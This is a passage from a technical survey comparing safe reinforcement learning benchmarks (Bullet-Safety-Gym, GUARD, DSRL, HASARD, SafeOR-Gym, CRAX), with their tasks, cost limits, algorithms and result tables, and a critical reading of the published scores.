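The Toronto group kept working on the software for several years. RepositoryStats' *safe-control-gym* page dates version 1.0.0 to 21 October 2024, and Ecosyste.ms recorded an upload on 1 May 2025. The repository was not archived then and had 712 stars. Another count, which is undated, lists 755.

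### Bullet-Safety-Gym: a free simulator and careful tuning

safe-control-gym runs on PyBullet, a free physics engine, which Yuan and colleagues chose at a time when MuJoCo was not yet fully open source. Gronauer (2022), in *Bullet-Safety-Gym*, gives a similar reason for building a suite on PyBullet, but it had largely lapsed by the time the report came out on 24 January 2022. DeepMind had already bought MuJoCo and announced that it would publish the source code that year, and Gronauer notes that most suites had become free to use.

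Gronauer also wanted to gather tasks from separate papers into one code base, because most groups still tested their algorithms on their own tasks. The suite has four robots (a ball, a four-wheeled car, a drone and the four-legged Ant) and four tasks, which makes 16 environments.

| Task | What earns reward | What incurs a cost | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | Moving fast around a circle | Leaving the zone between two boundaries | 25 |
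| Gather | Collecting apples | Touching a bomb | 0.2 |
| Reach | Getting to a series of goals | Touching an obstacle | 10, or 25 for Ant |
| Run | Running down an avenue | Crossing its edges or going too fast | 25 |

An episode lasts 250 steps for the ball, 500 for the car and the drone, and 1,000 for Ant. If each step outside the Circle zone has a cost of 1, the common limit of 25 allows the ball to spend 10% of its steps outside the zone and Ant 2.5%. In Gather, if touching a bomb has a cost of 1, a limit of 0.2 allows an average of one bomb every five episodes.

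The score depends only on the finished policy. Gronauer has in mind a designer who trains in a simulator and then transfers an already safe policy to a real robot. During training, the random variation in the robot's actions shrinks steadily towards zero, and the final test uses none.

Gronauer compared TRPO with four constrained algorithms: TRPO-Lagrangian, CPO, PCPO and primal-dual optimization (PDO), another method with an adjustable multiplier. For each constrained algorithm and task, Gronauer tried nine combinations of settings with four seeds each and reported the score from the combination that earned the most reward within the limit. TRPO-Lagrangian did best on 10 of the 16 tasks, counting two ties. PCPO met the limit on 14 tasks, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian on 13 each, and PDO on 12.

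CPO's score is surprising because CPO had exceeded the limit on nearly every task in Safety Gym. Like Ray and colleagues, Gronauer left out the original algorithm's learned failure predictor, so the predictor can't explain the difference. Gronauer attributes it to the shrinking random variation, which Ray and colleagues had kept constant. However, CPO also gave up a lot of reward. On Circle with the car, CPO earned 34% of TRPO's reward and TRPO-Lagrangian earned 76%, both within the limit.

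These scores are somewhat inflated because they come from the same runs used to choose the settings. No combination of settings worked well on every task, and all the algorithms were very sensitive to them. For example, TRPO-Lagrangian's cost oscillated more when Adam updated the multiplier than when plain gradient descent did. Gronauer recommends that anyone proposing a new algorithm also tune the baselines instead of running them with their default settings.

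On some tasks, every constrained algorithm failed. On Reach with the car, for example, none earned more than 4% of TRPO's reward. None of the algorithms avoided violations throughout training, and Gronauer doubts that on-policy methods of this type suit robots that must be safe from the start. The eight Circle and Run tasks, half of the suite, later became part of DSRL, and researchers were still using them through DSRL in September 2025.

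### GUARD: more robots, moving hazards and a limit of zero

*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) extends Safety Gym's code. Its predefined tasks use nine robots: Point, a drone, two mechanical arms (one with three joints and one with six), and five robots that walk, hop or swim. The tasks include reaching goals and pushing a ball, which is harder than pushing Safety Gym's box because the ball rolls away. There are also two new tasks: Chase, in which the robots follow moving targets, and Defense, in which they keep the targets out of a protected circle.

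Each task has either eight hazards or eight "ghosts", which are danger zones that drift towards the robot. Four tasks, nine robots and two kinds of danger make 72 combinations, and Zhao and colleagues published results for 45 of them.

All seven constrained algorithms in GUARD build on TRPO and use the same networks and training procedure, so differences between them come mostly from how they handle cost. This avoids one problem with Safety-Gymnasium's scores, which measure every algorithm against PPO even though the algorithms build on different base methods. Four of GUARD's seven are CPO, PCPO, TRPO-Lagrangian and a TRPO version of IPO. Of the other three, TRPO-FAC replaces the single Lagrange multiplier with a network that gives each state its own, TRPO-SL adds a safety layer, and TRPO-USL corrects an action in up to 20 small steps that lower its predicted long-term cost.

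The table gives the final reward and cost per episode on the Goal task with eight hazards, averaged over two seeds.

| Algorithm | Point | Ant | Three-joint arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO (ignores cost) | 26.2 / 7.5 | 59.4 / 8.0 | 19.9 / 23.9 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.5 / 2.5 | 35.0 / 2.8 | 6.1 / 2.1 |
| TRPO-FAC | 27.0 / 2.2 | 48.3 / 5.7 | 10.1 / 3.3 |
| CPO | 25.9 / 3.2 | 60.2 / 8.1 | 16.3 / 22.1 |
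| PCPO | 24.9 / 3.7 | 60.4 / 8.9 | 21.5 / 16.3 |
| TRPO-IPO | 20.3 / 4.4 | 2.6 / 6.3 | 2.4 / 12.6 |
| TRPO-SL | 19.1 / 3.5 | 24.1 / 46.0 | 4.2 / 0.5 |
| TRPO-USL | 24.7 / 7.0 | 59.2 / 9.2 | 15.7 / 8.7 |

With Point, TRPO-FAC had both the highest reward and the lowest cost. With the other robots, there was a trade-off between the two. With Ant, TRPO-Lagrangian cut TRPO's cost by 65% but lost 41% of its reward, while CPO reduced neither. With the arm, the safety layer had the lowest cost of any method, but with Ant its cost was almost six times TRPO's. Zhao and colleagues explain the Ant result by saying that a linear estimate of cost is too crude for a robot with such complicated movements.

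The paper's conclusions are inconsistent. It first says that the two correcting methods, TRPO-SL and TRPO-USL, reduce cost better than CPO, PCPO and the Lagrangian methods, but later says that Lagrangian methods are the safest and correcting methods the least safe. The scores mostly support the later statement. Across the nine Goal tasks with hazards, a Lagrangian method (TRPO-Lagrangian or TRPO-FAC) had the lowest cost on five, TRPO-SL on two and TRPO-USL on none.

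Zhao and colleagues set the cost limit to zero, and no algorithm reached it on any Goal or Push task. They all failed by Ray and colleagues' ranking rule, so they can be compared only by how much each one reduced cost and how much reward it lost. With the usual limit of 25, even TRPO, which ignores safety, would have passed all nine Goal tasks with hazards, where its cost ranged from 1.7 to 23.9.

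A limit of zero also changes how some of the algorithms behave. Cost can't go below zero, so the ordinary Lagrange multiplier can never fall, which may partly explain why TRPO-Lagrangian lost so much reward. IPO's logarithmic barrier is undefined once cost exceeds the limit, and with a limit of zero, any unsafe step is enough to exceed it. IPO's poor results are therefore little evidence of how it would do with a limit it could meet.

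According to the published equations, a ghost slows down as it approaches the robot and stops once it is within a set distance, so it is less of a threat than its name suggests. Zhao and colleagues write that replacing hazards with ghosts raised TRPO's cost for every robot, but in their results it rose for eight of the nine, in two cases by less than 3%, and fell for Point.

GUARD's results for CPO are closer to Safety Gym's than to Gronauer's, and the step size may partly explain this. Zhao and colleagues let the policy move by a KL divergence of up to 0.02 per update, whereas Gronauer tried values from 0.0001 to 0.001. CPO's worst-case violation grows with the square root of this value, so its guarantee is 4.5 to 14 times looser in GUARD than in Gronauer's study. The two studies also differ in robots, limits and random variation, and nobody has separated these effects.

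GUARD has a wider variety of robots than the other suites discussed so far, but its results use two seeds, too few to establish small differences between algorithms. It is also built on Safety Gym's code, which OpenAI no longer updates.

### DSRL: learning from recordings

Every algorithm described so far learns by acting, which sometimes causes harm. Offline reinforcement learning avoids harm during training because it learns a policy from a fixed set of recorded episodes, which a hospital or a car maker may already have.

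The learner also can't test its estimates. If no recorded driver took a bend at speed, a critic may wrongly estimate that doing so is safe, and the policy will then favour it. An online learner's next attempt would reveal the error, but in offline learning it goes unnoticed until someone uses the trained policy.

*D4RL* (Fu, 2020) introduced standard datasets for offline learning, but they included no safety costs. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) introduced DSRL, which keeps D4RL's format and adds a cost for every step. DSRL contains about 75,000 episodes from 38 tasks: 21 from Safety-Gymnasium, 8 from Bullet-Safety-Gym and 9 from MetaDrive, a driving simulator.

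Liu and colleagues produced the recordings by training seven constrained algorithms on the tasks, including CPO, FOCOPS and PID-Lagrangian versions of PPO, TRPO and SAC. They gradually raised or lowered the cost limit during training so that the agents acted with varying degrees of caution, and saved the episodes. They then plotted each episode by total cost and total reward and removed some episodes from the crowded parts of the plot, because otherwise a dataset would consist mostly of near-copies of the agents' most common behavior.

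Like Gronauer, they concluded that CPO's reputation had suffered from its implementation. They write that the Safety Gym version led many later papers to report poor results for CPO, and that their own version, with suitable settings, was safer on most tasks.

Three filters can make a dataset harder:

- One filter reduces the number of episodes to test how well a method learns from less data.
- Another removes episodes from a chosen region. Taking out the low-cost episodes with high rewards leaves a "tempting" dataset, in which the best rewards all come from dangerous behaviour.
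- A third takes up to 10% of the high-cost episodes and relabels them with a low cost and a high reward, as if reckless drivers had been lucky.

All of DSRL's data come from agents learning in simulators. Fu and colleagues had criticized earlier offline benchmarks for relying on partly trained agents, and their own benchmark, D4RL, added recordings of human demonstrators and hand-written controllers. DSRL has neither, but Liu and colleagues ask others to contribute real-world data.

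### Scoring a policy at three cost limits

Liu and colleagues test each method at three limits instead of one. The limits are 20, 40 and 80 for Safety-Gymnasium tasks and 10, 20 and 40 for the other two simulators. They use three seeds per limit and 20 test episodes per policy, so each published figure averages 180 episodes.

The normalized cost is again the cost divided by the limit, but the normalized reward places a policy between the lowest and highest rewards recorded for the task:

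$$\bar{R} = \frac{R - r_{\min}}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}} .$$

DSRL averages the normalized cost over the three limits and counts a method as safe if the average is below 1. This shows whether a method copes with both strict and loose limits, but a good result at one limit can hide a violation at another. Consider a policy that ignores the limit and always has the same cost $C$. Its average is

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{C}{20} + \frac{C}{40} + \frac{C}{80}\right) = \frac{C}{34.3},$$

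so it counts as safe with a cost of 34, which is 70% over the strictest limit.

This happened in the published results for BC-All, the simplest baseline, which imitates every recorded episode regardless of the limit. On PointGoal1 its normalized cost was 0.95, which corresponds to a cost of about 33. Liu and colleagues count it as safe on that task, although it met only two of the three limits.

### How the offline baselines fared

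BC-Safe imitates only the episodes that stayed within the limit. The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) uses the type of network used in language models to predict actions, given a target reward and a target cost. BCQ-Lag, BEAR-Lag and CPQ learn critics for reward and cost, as SAC-Lagrangian does. COptiDICE estimates how much weight each recorded step should have in training a safe policy. The table shows each method's average reward and cost, where a cost above 1 exceeds the limit.

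| Method | Safety-Gymnasium | Bullet-Safety-Gym | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-All | 0.46 / 3.03 | 0.64 / 3.36 | 0.42 / 2.06 |
| BC-Safe | 0.34 / 0.75 | 0.52 / 0.82 | 0.18 / 0.58 |
| CDT | 0.54 / 1.06 | 0.68 / 1.04 | 0.42 / 0.80 |
| BCQ-Lag | 0.50 / 3.29 | 0.74 / 3.11 | 0.54 / 2.05 |
| BEAR-Lag | 0.39 / 2.70 | 0.48 / 3.80 | 0.02 / 0.39 |
| CPQ | 0.27 / 2.79 | 0.33 / 1.12 | −0.06 / 0.06 |
| COptiDICE | 0.37 / 2.65 | 0.55 / 2.55 | 0.58 / 2.77 |

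Only BC-Safe, the simplest of the safety methods, was safe on average in all three simulators. It still exceeded the limit on 6 of the 29 robot tasks, and by a factor of more than three on level 2 of Circle with Car, although Liu and colleagues write in their appendix that it stayed within the limit on every task. They prefer CDT for its balance of safety and reward. CDT earned more reward than BC-Safe but exceeded the limit on 15 of the 29 tasks, so BC-Safe ranks higher by the constrained problem's own criterion.

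On the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, CDT was safe on all five velocity tasks but only 4 of the 16 navigation tasks. On HalfCheetah, it matched the highest recorded reward with a cost near zero, while BCQ-Lag's cost was 18 times the limit.

The methods with critics were too reckless on some tasks and too cautious on others. CPQ's cost was 12.5 times the limit on level 2 of Button with Car, yet on the driving tasks it had almost no cost and a slightly negative reward. Liu and colleagues attribute this to errors in the estimated cost. If the estimate is too low, the penalty vanishes, and if it is too high, the policy avoids doing anything useful. They argue that a small error in the critic rarely matters in ordinary offline learning, but can determine whether a policy passes or fails when there is a cost limit.

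Several methods that were safe on Bullet-Safety-Gym's Circle tasks were unsafe on the nearly identical tasks in Safety-Gymnasium. With the car, for example, CDT's cost was 0.95 times the limit in Bullet-Safety-Gym and 1.73 times the limit at level 1 in Safety-Gymnasium. Liu and colleagues suggest that Bullet-Safety-Gym's shorter episodes and longer time steps make learning easier.

Most methods became safer when trained on more episodes, and CDT coped best with few. Some methods did much worse when the data included falsely labelled episodes. On the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, for example, CPQ's reward fell and its cost rose. On the Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, training on "tempting" datasets usually produced policies with high rewards and high costs.

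DSRL has become a standard test for new offline methods. *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (2024) uses it, as does *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which keeps the original three limits and three seeds. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (September 2025) covers all 38 tasks. Because the recordings and the reward scale are fixed, a new method can train on the same experience as the 2023 baselines. But researchers still have to run the resulting policy in the three simulators to score it, so DSRL depends on ageing software such as Safety-Gymnasium.

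## Camera images and operations research: HASARD and SafeOR-Gym (2025)

Most of the suites so far give the agent a simulated robot or vehicle and a list of numbers describing its surroundings. In 2025 two groups argued that such tasks are too narrow. HASARD has the agent act on first-person images, and SafeOR-Gym replaces robots with power grids, warehouses and chemical plants.

### HASARD: acting on what the camera shows

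Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025), in *HASARD*, object that existing 3D benchmarks for learning from images contain only simple navigation tasks. That is slightly too strong, because some of Safety-Gymnasium's camera tasks involve operating machines or moving boxes. (Tristan Tomilin also led the work on CRAX, which can train agents from pixels too.)

HASARD runs on ViZDoom, a research platform built on the 1993 video game *Doom*. It has six tasks, each at three levels of difficulty. The Farama Foundation includes HASARD in *Third-party environments*, a list of add-ons on the ViZDoom website.

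| Task | What earns reward | What incurs a cost | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | Delivering weapons to a drop-off zone | Carrying too heavy a load | 50 |
| Volcanic Venture | Collecting items on platforms | Stepping into lava | 50 |
| Precipice Plunge | Climbing down a cave | Falling too far | 50 |
| Remedy Rush | Collecting health items | Picking up harmful items | 5 |
| Collateral Damage | Hitting hostile units with rockets | Harming neutral units | 5 |
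| Detonator's Dilemma | Blowing up barrels | Harming neutral units | 5 |

The cost depends on how severe the event is, so a long fall adds more cost than a short one, and a limit of 50 doesn't mean 50 unsafe steps. Tomilin and colleagues chose the limits by experiment so that they are difficult to meet but leave some margin for error.

Safety Gym's lidar covers every direction, but a HASARD agent sees only what is in front of it and not hidden by a wall, so it has to remember where weapons and pits are after it turns away. Before jumping off a ledge, it has to judge the drop from a flat image, and before firing a rocket, it has to predict where a neutral unit will be when the rocket lands.

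Tomilin and colleagues measured part of this difficulty by making the images easier to read. When they coloured each pixel by object type, PID-Lagrangian earned 21% more reward on level 2 of Armament Burden at a similar cost. When they added the distance to each point, PPO earned 34% more on level 2 of Precipice Plunge. PPO does not use the cost signal, so the second gain is unrelated to the safety constraint.

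### Armament Burden, level by level

The agent has to find a weapon, pick it up and carry it to the delivery zone. It earns no reward for walking towards the weapon or the zone. Each weapon adds to its load, and a load above its carrying capacity incurs a cost and slows it down. If two weapons lie close together but exceed the limit combined, taking both saves a second trip. However, the agent then incurs a cost on the way back, and may not save time because it walks more slowly.

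At level 2, obstacles and uneven ground hide the weapons and the delivery zone, so the agent has to explore, and it can reach some places only by jumping. Patterned walls and floors also make the weapons harder to spot. Level 3 adds decoys, which weigh the agent down but earn nothing, and pits of acid, which kill it and incur a high cost. The agent can jump over a pit with a light load, but with a heavy one it may need another route.

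The other tasks get harder in different ways. The platforms in Volcanic Venture stay still at level 1, change their layout at intervals at level 2, and also sway at level 3. Collateral Damage can get harder with fewer, faster enemies.

### The HASARD results

Tomilin and colleagues trained six algorithms for 500 million steps with five seeds each, using a reduced set of actions. Four are constrained methods built on PPO: PPO-Lagrangian, PID-Lagrangian, Sauté RL and P3O. The other two are plain PPO and PPO with a fixed penalty on cost. The table gives reward and cost for plain PPO and for PID-Lagrangian ("PID"), which they consider arguably the best of the six.

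| Task | PPO, level 1 | PID, level 1 | PPO, level 2 | PID, level 2 | PPO, level 3 | PID, level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | 9.7 / 109.3 | 9.0 / 49.8 | 4.2 / 99.6 | 5.5 / 50.3 | 2.0 / 118.2 | 2.8 / 33.9 |
| Volcanic Venture | 51.6 / 172.9 | 45.2 / 50.5 | 38.3 / 186.4 | 33.5 / 50.4 | 42.2 / 347.8 | 25.8 / 49.0 |
| Precipice Plunge | 243.4 / 475.6 | 231.5 / 43.9 | 324.7 / 608.1 | 162.2 / 50.8 | 487.2 / 894.2 | 54.0 / 49.6 |
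| Remedy Rush | 50.8 / 52.4 | 38.2 / 4.90 | 61.9 / 62.2 | 32.9 / 5.15 | 53.2 / 68.3 | 13.5 / 5.14 |
| Collateral Damage | 78.6 / 41.1 | 43.3 / 5.03 | 53.6 / 61.1 | 27.2 / 5.12 | 34.9 / 84.4 | 14.5 / 4.97 |
| Detonator's Dilemma | 29.7 / 14.3 | 26.5 / 5.25 | 40.1 / 19.6 | 20.8 / 4.92 | 49.4 / 23.7 | 20.5 / 4.87 |

The next table shows on how many of the six tasks each algorithm's average cost was within the limit.

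| Algorithm | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO with a fixed penalty | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Sauté RL | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| PID-Lagrangian | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| P3O | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Tomilin and colleagues write that PID-Lagrangian consistently met the constraints. It strictly met them in only 9 of 18 cases, but it never exceeded the limit by more than 5%. The fixed penalty met the limit in 11 cases, partly by teaching the agent to do nothing. On level 2 of Remedy Rush, for example, the agent earned a reward of 0.01. P3O met the limit in 10 cases but exceeded it more than eightfold on level 3 of Precipice Plunge. Sauté RL also exceeded the limit more than eightfold on level 1 of the same task, even though it is meant to enforce the limit in every episode.

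### What defeated the agents in HASARD

PPO trains without the safety constraint, so its scores help to separate the difficulty of a task from the difficulty of its constraint. In Armament Burden, PPO's reward fell by four-fifths between level 1 and level 3, and PID-Lagrangian's fell by about 70%. Most of PID-Lagrangian's drop probably comes from the task, since PPO's reward fell at least as sharply. In Precipice Plunge, PPO's reward doubled from level 1 to level 3 while PID-Lagrangian's fell by three-quarters, which shows that the agent could learn to get down the cave but not to do so safely.

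That doesn't show whether the agent learned badly or the limit rules out a high reward. We can tell from another algorithm's score if that algorithm stayed within the limit. On level 1 of Precipice Plunge, PPO-Lagrangian got a reward of 147 with a cost of 45, whereas the fixed penalty got 238 with a cost of 0.7. A safe agent could therefore get almost as much reward as PPO, so PPO-Lagrangian's reward was low because it learned badly.

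On level 2 of Armament Burden, the fixed-penalty method got a reward of 7.6 at a cost of only 6.2, while PPO got a reward of 4.2. Overloading slows the agent down, so more caution would have raised PPO's reward even though PPO ignores cost. Tomilin and colleagues describe PPO's rewards as upper bounds for every task, but on this task PPO beat only Sauté RL at level 2 and only the fixed-penalty method at level 3.

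The clearest evidence comes from an experiment with training order. Tomilin and colleagues trained one PID-Lagrangian agent for 300 million steps on level 3, the hardest, and another for 100 million steps on each level in turn. On Remedy Rush, the agent trained on all three levels stayed within the limit and earned 18.8, compared with 6.7 for the agent trained only on level 3. Even 500 million steps on level 3 alone had yielded only 13.5. On Collateral Damage, the agent trained on all three levels earned about a third more, though both agents slightly exceeded the limit. So PID-Lagrangian could learn a better safe policy on Remedy Rush, but not by starting on level 3. Early penalties there may have taught the agent to stay put, as they may have done with Doggo in Safety Gym.

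### SafeOR-Gym: planning instead of driving

Operations research uses mathematics to plan things such as production, deliveries and power supply. Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues (2025) argue in *SafeOR-Gym* that robot benchmarks have limited relevance to these industries, where a plan often combines yes-or-no decisions with quantities and a choice made now restricts what is possible hours later. Their suite has nine problems and works directly with OmniSafe. They tested eight of OmniSafe's algorithms with a cost limit of 25.

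| Problem | What the agent decides | Example of a violation | Algorithms within the limit (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory management | How much to order on each supply route | Ordering more than is allowed | 8 |
| Grid storage | Generator output and battery use | Power flows that don't balance | 6 |
| Unit commitment | Which generators run, and at what power | Changing output too quickly | 5 |
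| Grid expansion | Where to build generators and lines | Leaving a region short of power | 4 |
| Production and maintenance | How hard to run compressors and when to service them | Servicing a compressor too late | 1 |
| Blending | What to buy, mix and sell | A blend that fails its specification | 0 |
| Resource task network | How much of each material to process | Stock outside its permitted range | 0 |
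| State task network | The same, plus which machine to use | Using a machine that is busy | 0 |
| Air separation | Hourly output of liquid gases | Overfilling a tank | 0 |

Two of the problems come in two versions, and the table counts the simpler version of each. They are all unlike driving round hazards, but much tidier than real industrial problems. Only one variant, in which compressors break down at random, involves chance. Because everything else is known in advance, Gurobi, a commercial optimization program, can calculate the best possible plan. Ramanujam and colleagues use its results as a standard of comparison, which none of the robot suites has.

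### Running five generators for a day

In the simpler version of unit commitment, the agent controls five generators for 24 hours. Each hour it observes their recent on-off history, their current output and a forecast of demand. It then decides which generators should be on and how much power each should produce. The policy outputs ten numbers between −1 and 1, and the environment converts five of them into on-off decisions.

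The reward is the negative of the hour's expenses:

$$r_t = -\sum_i \big(a_i p_i^2 + b_i p_i + c_i\big) - K_t - C^{LS} s_t - C^{R} \max(0,\, R - R_t) .$$

The sum is the expense of producing power $p_i$ at each generator, and $K_t$ is the expense of starting and stopping them. The last two terms penalize unmet demand $s_t$ and spare capacity $R_t$ below the required reserve $R$.

Costs come from instructions that the machines can't follow. A generator that has just started must stay on for a minimum time, and one that has just stopped must stay off, to prevent wear. There is also a limit on how fast output can change. If a generator stays on, a request to move from $p_t$ to $p_{t+1}$ costs

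$$P \max\big(p_{t+1} - p_t - RU,\;\; p_t - p_{t+1} - RD,\;\; 0\big),$$

where $RU$ and $RD$ are the largest rise and fall allowed in an hour and $P$ is a penalty factor. Suppose a generator produces 50 megawatts, can add 20 in an hour, and the agent asks for 90. With $P = 1$ the cost is 20, and the environment raises the output to 70 instead.

If no other generator covers the missing 20 megawatts, some customers lose power, which lowers the reward but adds nothing to the cost. A policy with zero cost can therefore still cause blackouts. Ramanujam and colleagues say they reserve costs for safety-critical or physical constraints and put lesser failures, such as a late delivery, into the reward. But they treat unmet demand for electricity inconsistently, because in the grid-expansion problem it counts as a cost.

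The results for the five generators show why both numbers matter. Expenses here include the penalties for unmet demand and missing reserve.

| Algorithm | Expenses above the optimum | Constraint cost (limit 25) |
|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 11% | 9.2 |
| FOCOPS | 12% | 0 |
| SAC with a PID multiplier | 13% | 41.7 |
| CPO | 20% | 5.6 |
| CRPO | 20% | 8.6 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 51% | 153.1 |
| DDPG-Lagrangian | 71% | 108.0 |
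| P3O | 182% | 0 |

P3O gave the generators no impossible instructions, yet its expenses were almost three times the optimum.

### Which algorithms coped

The main comparison covers eight environments, including both versions of the maintenance problem. TRPO-Lagrangian met the limit in five of them and CPO in four. CRPO, P3O and FOCOPS each met it in three, SAC-Lagrangian in two, and DDPG-Lagrangian and SAC with a PID multiplier in one each. The three weakest are the off-policy methods. Ramanujam and colleagues suggest that the data these methods store, collected by earlier policies, misrepresent the current policy's cost.

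On the maintenance problem without random breakdowns, both SAC methods had a cost of 11,461, about 458 times the limit. They also had the highest reward, −274, because they saved money by leaving demand unmet and compressors unserviced. TRPO-Lagrangian, the only algorithm within the limit, had a reward of −1,273.

Ramanujam and colleagues nonetheless class the two SAC methods as the best performers on that problem. Their ranking doesn't use the limit. It scales reward and violation to between 0 and 1 and computes

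$$S_\alpha = \alpha \tilde{R} - (1-\alpha)\tilde{C}$$

for 101 values of $\alpha$, the weight on reward. The algorithm that wins for the most values is the best performer. Going by the published scores, the SAC methods win whenever $\alpha$ is above about 0.6, TRPO-Lagrangian wins below about 0.36, and FOCOPS wins in between. The paper does warn that scaling can shrink large violations. Under Ray and colleagues' rule, TRPO-Lagrangian would rank first and the SAC methods would be disqualified.

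### Hard tasks and hard constraints in SafeOR-Gym

All eight algorithms finished the inventory problem with zero constraint cost, so the differences in their rewards come from how well they learned to manage stock. The best earned 7,599, about a third below the optimum of 11,266, and the worst earned −14,387. A textbook rule, which orders a fixed quantity whenever stock falls to a set level, earned 10,949. Ramanujam and colleagues don't report the rule's constraint cost, so its comparison with the algorithms is incomplete.

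In blending, the five on-policy algorithms earned almost no reward and still had costs of 180 to 270. A single total cost also doesn't show that, during training, CPO, CRPO and TRPO-Lagrangian stopped breaking the storage limits but increasingly broke the rule against filling and emptying a blender at the same time.

Ramanujam and colleagues attribute the algorithms' poor results to the structure of the problems. In a factory schedule, a tiny change in the policy's output can start another job, tie up a machine and make a later job impossible, whereas a small change in steering usually shifts a car's path only slightly. Gradient-based training works poorly when small changes have such abrupt effects, and the harm may appear many steps after the decision that caused it. This is plausible, but the experiments don't isolate it. They include no algorithm that ignores the constraints, so they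 can't show whether an agent could learn these schedules without them.

The two factory-scheduling problems also raise doubts about the test itself. On the resource task network, CPO, CRPO, P3O and TRPO-Lagrangian all ended with a cost of exactly 71, although they enforce the limit in quite different ways. The environment may make some of that cost hard to avoid. Its published formula converts the policy's lowest output into the minimum batch size for a job. If that minimum is above zero, the policy has no way to request nothing, so it will keep requesting jobs while the machines are busy, and the environment adds to the cost each time it cancels one.

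Training may also have been too short. Ramanujam and colleagues describe slow learning on both problems, yet most of the on-policy runs on them took only about eight minutes, while most of those on unit commitment took more than four hours. Some of that gap may reflect differences in simulation speed, but a longer run would be an easy way to check whether more training helps.

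## CRAX (2026): the same kind of tasks on graphics processors

During training, a simulator computes how the robot moves, and neural networks choose its actions and learn from the results. The networks usually run on a graphics processor (GPU), a chip that performs thousands of simple calculations at once. In Safety-Gymnasium's navigation and velocity tasks, the simulator runs on an ordinary processor (CPU), which has at most a few dozen cores and can simulate only about that many robots at a time. The GPU is therefore idle for much of the run because new data arrives too slowly.

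At 20,000 steps per second, a run of 500 million steps takes about seven hours, and a thorough study needs a run for every combination of algorithm, task, seed and setting. Tomilin and colleagues built CRAX to make studies of that size practical.

### Simulation and learning on one chip

CRAX runs on MuJoCo XLA (MJX), a version of the MuJoCo simulator for GPUs written with JAX, a library that compiles numerical Python code for these chips. CRAX compiles the physics, the collection of experience and the policy update into a single program, so data doesn't have to move between the CPU and the GPU. *MuJoCo Playground* (2025), a robot-learning framework from Google DeepMind, also uses MJX to train policies entirely on the GPU.

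In the standard setup, 2,048 copies of a task run in parallel. The policy network chooses an action for every copy at once, the simulator advances all the copies by one step, and the cycle repeats. Each copy contributes about 244,000 of the 500 million steps.

Tomilin and colleagues compared the two suites on a machine with a 72-core CPU and an NVIDIA H100 GPU. Safety-Gymnasium ran at 5,000 to 20,000 steps per second and CRAX at about 340,000 to 1 million. In a separate test on PointGoal1, Safety-Gymnasium reached about 3,000 steps per second and ran out of memory beyond 256 copies of the environment, while CRAX reached about 300,000 steps per second with about 8,192 copies.

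The CRAX paper estimates that its full evaluation takes two weeks on one H100 and would take nearly a year with Safety-Gymnasium. The second estimate may be too low, because eight algorithms, eight tasks, three levels and ten seeds make 1,920 runs, or 960 billion steps, which would take a year and a half even at 20,000 steps per second.

Researchers were simulating robots on GPUs before CRAX. According to *Isaac Lab* (2025), Isaac Gym cut training times from days to hours, and Ji and colleagues used it for their robot-hand tasks. The *mjx-safety-gym* package on PyPI is a separate conversion of OpenAI's Safety Gym to MJX. CRAX adds a wider range of safety tasks and a set of baselines that run at the same speed.

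### Eight tasks at three levels

Four of CRAX's eight tasks come from Safety-Gymnasium and four are new. CRAX has eight robots, but the main experiments use one per task.

| Task | Origin | Robot tested | What incurs a cost | Levels 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Inherited | Point | Entering or touching a hazard | 12, 16 and 20 hazards |
| Push | Inherited | Point | Entering or touching a hazard | Target still, slow and fast |
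| Circle | Inherited | Point | Leaving the boundary or approaching a hazard | Tighter boundary; 0, 1 and 2 hazards |
| Velocity | Inherited | Humanoid | Going too fast | Limit of 1.41, 1.06 and 0.71 m/s |
| Height | New | Humanoid | Rising too high | Limit of 1.30, 1.15 and 1.00 m |
| Pathway | New | Walker2d (two legs) | Stepping into a danger zone | Gaps of up to 6, 4 and 2 m |
| Reach | New | Reacher (a two-part arm) | Any part of the arm crossing a hazard | 4, 7 and 10 hazards |
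| Lift | New | Spider (six legs) | A restricted foot touching the floor | 2, 3 and 4 restricted feet |

At level 1, the Velocity limits match those in Safety-Gymnasium's documentation, which are half of PPO's top speed. Level 3 halves the limits again, to a quarter of PPO's top speed.

In Goal, all the hazards at level 1 are zones the robot can drive through, whereas levels 2 and 3 add eight solid obstacles. For a round zone of radius $r$, the cost at distance $d_i$ from its centre is proportional to

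$$\max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{d_i}{r}\right).$$

If the scale factor is 1, a step at the centre has a cost of 1, a step halfway to the edge has a cost of 0.5, and a step at the edge has a cost of 0. In Safety-Gymnasium all three would have the same cost. Pathway squares this quantity, so the halfway step would have a cost of 0.25, and touching a zone with the edge of a foot has a much lower cost than landing in the middle.

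### Why the scores don't carry over

A CRAX score on Goal or Push can't be compared with a published Safety-Gymnasium score on the task of the same name. Tomilin and colleagues made the tasks harder, with more goals and denser hazards of several shapes inside a walled arena, because longer training was practical. The graded costs also change what a limit of 25 allows. CRAX's Point robot is a sphere that can move in any direction, whereas the older one has to turn before it can drive in a new direction.

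CRAX's main experiments also use a much larger training budget of 500 million steps. OmniSafe's *Case Study* trains its algorithms for 10 million steps, and *SB-TRPO* (2025), which introduces a new algorithm, uses 20 million.

Velocity tasks are easier to match, because each consists of a standard robot and a speed limit. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian on Ant Velocity in both suites, using the OmniSafe library for Safety-Gymnasium and their own code for CRAX. They ran ten seeds of 2 million steps in each suite, with a speed limit of 2.62, a cost limit of 25 and episodes of 1,000 steps.

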